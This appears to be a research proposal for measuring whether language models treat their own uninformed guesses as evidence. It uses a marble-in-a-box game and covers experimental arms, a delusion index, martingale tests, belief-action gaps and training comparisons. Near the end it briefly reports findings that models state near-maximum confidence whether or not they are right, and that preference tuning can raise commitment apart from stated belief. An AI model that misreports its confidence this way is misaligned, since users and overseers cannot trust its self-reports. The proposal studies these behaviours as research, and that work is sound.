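Measuring overconfidence after a guess requires a fact the model has no information about. Kumaran and colleagues asked about real cities, and about three quarters of Gemma's first answers were right, so some confidence in them was justified. The experiment proposed below removes that justification. Its results are unknown, but published studies have tried most of its parts.

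### One trial

A program puts a marble in one of two boxes, choosing at random in each trial, so the model's weights hold no information about where it is. The user's message contains a log of 50 earlier rounds. In each round, a guide read a note about the marble's location and named a box, and the log records the guide's answer and whether the marble was in that box. The guide was right 45 times (90%). The user then asks the model to take the guide's place in round 51, but doesn't give it a note. The model names a box.

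The program then measures how likely the model thinks it is that this box holds the marble. It can do so in three ways:

- It reads the probabilities the model gives to "marble" and "empty" as the next word of the record. This works even for a base model that doesn't follow instructions.
- It asks the model for a percentage.
- It offers the model a bet.

Each measurement uses its own copy of the conversation, so none can influence another. Kumaran and colleagues similarly recorded a model's confidence in its first answer without leaving any trace of the measurement in the next turn, which isn't possible with human subjects.

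The model should be asked for a percentage. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used ten labels, from "No chance" for probabilities of 0 to 0.1 up to "Almost certain" for 0.9 to 1. In the marble game, a sound model should answer 0.5 and a deluded one 0.9, and both values fall on the boundary between two labels.

The guide's answers appear in the log, and the model's answer appears in its own turn. If both appeared in the log, they would be the same text, so no model could correctly give one a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5.

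### The delusion index

Let p be the probability the model gives to its named box after naming it. If the model treats its answer as an intervention, p is 0.5. If it conditions on the answer as though the guide had given it, p is 0.9. The delusion index places a model between these values:

index = (p − 0.5) / 0.4

A sound model scores 0, a fully deluded model scores 1, and a report of 0.7 scores 0.5. A negative score means that the model is less confident in its own guess than a sound model would be. A score well above 1 means that the model is more confident than trust in the guide could justify, so something other than the delusion must be contributing to its confidence.

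Dividing by 0.4 assumes that the model has learned from the log how reliable the guide is. After seeing 45 right answers in 50, an ideal learner with no prior idea of the guide's accuracy would estimate it at 46/52, or about 0.88. A language model may do worse, so some trials should add a new answer from the guide to the log and ask the model how likely that answer is to be right. If the model assigns it a probability of 0.7, a fully deluded model would also assign 0.7 to its own answer, and the divisor should be 0.2. If the model assigns the guide's answer only 0.5, it has not learned from the log that the guide is informed, and a low index is uninformative.

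Bets can provide the same index without asking the model for a number. If a correct bet earns 1 point and a wrong one loses about 1.9, 3 or 5.7 points, betting is worthwhile when the probability of being correct is above 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85, respectively. A model that bets when the loss is 1.9 points but passes when it is 3 is acting as if p were about 0.7, which gives an index of about 0.5.

### Four sources for the same answer

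The main comparison uses four arms that differ in where the answer comes from:

- **Sampled:** the model names a box in its own turn.
- **Prefilled:** the program puts the same words in the model's turn.
- **User:** the same words appear in the user's message, which also says that the user has seen no note.
- **Coin toss:** the words appear in the model's turn, and the next message says that a coin toss chose them.

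The coin-toss arm is the baseline. The correct probability for the named box in this arm is 0.5, so any excess must come from copying, misinterpreting the game or a general tendency to treat text as true. The probability in the sampled arm minus that in the coin-toss arm is an estimate of the residual delusion.

The user arm tests whether the speaker matters. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), every model tested was more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when the user supplied it. The study explains this as a kind of self-consistency, in which the model treats having given an answer as evidence that it was confident. That inference could not justify a high p in the marble game, because nothing in the context favours either box.

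The prefilled arm is less informative than it appears. A network computes the same probabilities from the same words in the same positions, whether the model generated those words or they were prefilled. The sampled and prefilled arms should therefore agree exactly, apart from numerical noise, and their agreement confirms only that the software works. The exception is when the model reasoned before answering and the prefill leaves out that reasoning.

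A second set of prefills would be more useful. In these, a coin chooses the box, so the model often reads an answer that it would not have given. This also controls for a preference between the boxes. Suppose a model gives box 1 a probability of 0.8 for no good reason and samples its answers accordingly. Without any delusion, its average p is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

which gives an index of 0.45. When a coin chooses the prefill, the average is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. In the sampled arm, the experimenter can correct for such a preference by also measuring the probability of each box just before the model answers.

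### Why a martingale test would miss the delusion

Researchers can also check a model's belief updates against the martingale property, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. The property is that a Bayesian's current belief equals the average of the possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, because a Bayesian can't expect evidence to move a belief in a particular direction.

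Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied it to language models. Suppose a model has seen results for 50 patients in a drug trial. It can predict the next result directly, or it can first invent some of the missing patients and then predict. Because the invented patients add no information, the two predictions should agree after averaging over many invented sequences:

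P(Z_{n+1} = z | z_1, …, z_n) = E[P(Z_{n+k} = z | z_1, …, z_n, Z_{n+1}, …, Z_{n+k−1})]

Here z_1 to z_n are the observed results, and the average is over the results the model invents. Falck and colleagues call a change in the average an introspective hallucination, because the model changed its prediction by querying itself. They tested models including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4 on series of coin flips. After 50 observed flips, most models passed when they invented another 25, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common when they invented 100.

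An introspective hallucination sounds like a delusion, but a fully deluded model can pass this test. Before it answers, it gives box 1 a probability of 0.5. If it names box 1, that probability rises to 0.9, and if it names box 2, it falls to 0.1. It names each box half the time, so its average belief in box 1 is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Every individual belief is wrong, but the errors cancel on average, as they do with invented coin flips. A Bayesian who starts with no idea of a coin's bias gives heads a probability of 1/2. After observing one head, the Bayesian gives the next head a probability of 2/3, and after one tail, 1/3. If the model invents the first flip and then updates in the same way, its prediction moves to 2/3 or 1/3 because of a flip that never happened, but its average prediction is still 1/2.

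The test compares the model only with itself, so it can't detect the delusion. A deluded model reasons correctly about a world in which an informed guide gives the answers, and when it samples from its own predictions, the answers have the frequencies that world would produce. Asking about "the box you are about to name" doesn't help, because the deluded model already expects that answer to be right 90% of the time. The mistake shows up only when we compare the named box with the marble's actual location, and they match half the time.

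The cancellation depends on how the program samples. At temperature 0, a tiny preference for box 1 makes the model name it every time, which raises the model's average belief in box 1 from 0.5 to 0.9. A delusion can therefore cause a model to fail the martingale test, but passing the test does not rule out a delusion.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use a related test on chains of thought. They fit a line to the change in a model's belief against its starting belief:

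Δb = β1 × b_prior + β0 + error

The score is the slope β1, which is positive when high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, a pattern called belief entrenchment. Models answered questions about future events, disputed opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper, and another model judged the belief expressed at each step. The score was positive in 51 of 54 chain-of-thought setups. The test can't replace the delusion index, because every starting belief in the marble game should be 0.5, and estimating a slope requires starting beliefs that vary.

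In He and colleagues' table, DeepSeek R1 had lower entrenchment scores than DeepSeek V3 in eight of nine comparisons, although all nine of R1's scores were positive. R1's reinforcement learning may have reduced entrenchment, but He and colleagues measured it per reasoning step, so a model that takes more steps could still move further in total. They also say they have not studied such reasoning models systematically.

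### Measuring belief separately from action

A model could learn not to act on its guesses while still believing them. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, developed a way to measure this kind of mismatch. They studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a small grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs by asking it direct questions and by training probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from the model's internal activations. They also cut off the model's reasoning at intermediate points, forced it to choose a move, and recorded the probability of each option.

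Their belief-action gap is the expected value that an agent loses by not taking the best action given its own beliefs:

gap = max_a′ E[V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

where a is the action it took, V(s, a) is the value of taking that action in state s, and both averages use the agent's estimated belief about the state. Okcu and colleagues had to infer the values from the agent's choices. In the marble game the stakes supply them. With +1 for a correct bet and −3 for a wrong one, a bet is worth 4p − 3 on average and a pass is worth 0. A model that states 0.9 but passes has a gap of 0.6. One that states 0.5 but bets has a gap of 1.

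For gpt-oss-20b, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the probes located the agent's position less precisely after reasoning. Reasoning can apparently bring actions into line with beliefs without making the beliefs more accurate. The marble game should therefore be run both with and without reasoning before the bet, so that an experimenter doesn't mistake closer agreement between belief and action for a more accurate belief.

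Okcu and colleagues calculated the gap from the probes and analysed direct reports separately. A report requires a separate run of the model, which may bring out information that the model didn't use when it acted. In three examples, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and still walked into it. Similarly, a model may state a probability of 0.5 for its guess after betting as if the probability were 0.9.

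A probe on the model's activations could give a second estimate of its belief in the marble game. The experimenter would train the probe to distinguish boxes named by the guide from boxes chosen by a coin flip, then apply it to boxes the model named. If the activations for the model's answers resemble those for the guide's, the model may be treating its own answers as informed. Varying the wording and position of the training answers would keep the probe from relying on those cues to tell the two kinds apart.

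Even a successful probe would not show that the information affects the bet. When Okcu and colleagues pushed activations in the direction associated with a particular move, the agent chose that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a random push. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), however, amplifying the internal representation of a belief moved decisions in the intended direction more often than chance.

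Forced choices are easier to interpret. The program can interrupt a reasoning model just before and just after it first names a box, and force a bet each time. If the model is much more willing to bet after naming the box, reading the name probably caused the increase. If it was already willing to bet before then, the cause came earlier.

### Which models to compare

The first comparison needs one model with public checkpoints from every training stage: base, SFT, DPO and RLVR. Olmo 3 32B is a good candidate, and *From Simulation to Enaction* has used its checkpoints to show that the model begins to process its own text differently at the SFT stage. Plain speaker labels can replace the chat format for the base checkpoint.

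These checkpoints can show when the index falls but not why, because each stage changes the data as well as the method. To isolate the cause, the experimenter should train two copies of the SFT checkpoint on the marble game, one on its own samples and the other on the same number of rounds played by a different model, with the same rewards and number of updates.

The cancellation proof implies that rounds from another model that hasn't seen a note should work as well as the learner's own. The experiment therefore needs a third copy that learns from a model that does see the note. If the theory is right, the index will fall in the first two copies and stay high in the third. If it falls only in the first, a model's own text has some effect that the theory doesn't include.

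Half of each copy's training rounds should offer a bet on the guide's answer. With stakes of +1 and −3, this bet earns an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, while a bet on an uninformed answer loses an average of 1. Without these rounds, a model could earn the maximum reward by refusing every bet, and we could mistake its refusals for a cure. The stakes should also vary, because with a single threshold of 0.75, the model's belief could stop falling at 0.74, which would leave the index at 0.6.

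Two further variations would test the predictions about RLHF and RLVR. The first changes whether the reward depends on the later bet. In one version the model receives the payoff of its bet, and in the other it receives 1 point for naming the right box and doesn't see the bet until testing. The 1-point reward doesn't depend on the belief, so the index should not fall in that version.

The second is the strength of the KL penalty. If a bet earns 0.1 or loses 0.3, rewards are not rescaled, and the starting model bets 95% of the time, the formula for the best policy predicts betting rates of about 87% at β = 0.1, 61% at β = 0.04 and less than 0.1% at β = 0.01. If the model's betting rate did not change with β, that would be evidence that something other than the penalty preserves its habits.

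### How many trials

To compare the average p in two arms, let σ be the standard deviation of p within an arm and δ the smallest difference worth detecting. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, each arm needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

With δ = 0.05 and an assumed σ of 0.2, which a pilot should check, n is about 250. A difference of 0.05 in p is 0.125 on the delusion index. Four arms on four checkpoints would take about 4,000 trials, which is modest compared with the 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions that Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B.

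Testing whether the difference between the sampled and coin-toss arms has changed between checkpoints means combining four averages instead of two, which doubles the requirement to about 500 trials per arm. A single bet is a yes or no, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5, so detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in the betting rate could take almost 1,600 trials per arm. About 100 are enough for a difference of 20 points. Using the same logs in every arm would reduce these numbers if a model's answers to the same log are correlated.

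More trials can't make up for too few training runs. Two copies trained the same way can differ by chance, so the comparison between training methods should treat each run's average as one observation. If those averages have a standard deviation of 0.05, five runs per method can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.1 in p, or 0.25 on the index.

### What each hypothesis predicts

These predictions are for the sampled arm, in copies trained on their own samples with a reward for the bet. The new game has the same structure but different content, such as a librarian who usually knows which of two invented people wrote a paper. A correct bet earns 1 and a wrong one loses 3.

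| Hypothesis | Stated probability, trained game | Bet, trained game | Stated probability, new game | Bet, new game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full removal | 0.5 | Passes | 0.5 | Passes |
| Removal only on rewarded tasks | 0.5 | Passes | 0.9 | Bets |
| Removal in actions but not in stated beliefs | 0.9 | Passes | 0.9 | Passes |
| No removal | 0.9 | Bets | 0.9 | Bets |

Under every hypothesis, the model should state 0.5 and pass when a coin chose the box, and state 0.9 and bet when the guide named it. A model that fails either check doesn't belong in the table. Real results may well fall between the rows, for example if a model passes in the new game but states 0.7.

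### What could imitate a delusion, or hide one

The model's answer may reflect real knowledge of where the marble is. If the log puts the marble in box 1 more often, or alternates between the boxes, the model may find the pattern and have good reason to trust its answer. The program should balance the log and check that the model's answers are right about half the time. In 250 trials, accuracy between 44% and 56% is compatible with chance.

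A model could predict "marble" by copying the log, where the word follows the guide's answer in 45 of the 50 rounds, without any belief about the new round. The coin-toss arm has the same log, so subtracting its result removes most of this effect. Another check is to ask about the box that the model did not name, since a deluded model should give that box only a 10% chance of holding the marble.

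A model that answers in a full sentence may recognise its own phrasing, since a user would probably have worded the answer differently. The main version should therefore restrict answers to "box 1" or "box 2". Even then, a model may make more confident predictions in its own turn. *From Simulation to Enaction* found that post-trained models' next-word predictions have three to four times less entropy on their own text than on other text. If a model initially gave one box a 60% probability and this sharpening tripled its log odds, it would report 77% without treating its answer as evidence. The measurement before the answer would reveal the initial preference. Sharpening alone would not move a model that starts at exactly 50%.

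A model's stated confidence can differ from the confidence its behaviour shows. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a simple percentage, whether or not they are right. A model that always says 99% scores 1.2 on the index in every arm, so only its bets and next-word probabilities are useful.

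Post-training can also change how committed a model is to an answer without changing what it reports believing. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) found this after preference fine-tuning, and Kumaran found that stated confidence follows commitment more closely than correctness. If the DPO checkpoint bets on its guesses more often than the SFT checkpoint but gives them the same next-word probabilities, greater commitment explains the difference better than a stronger delusion does.
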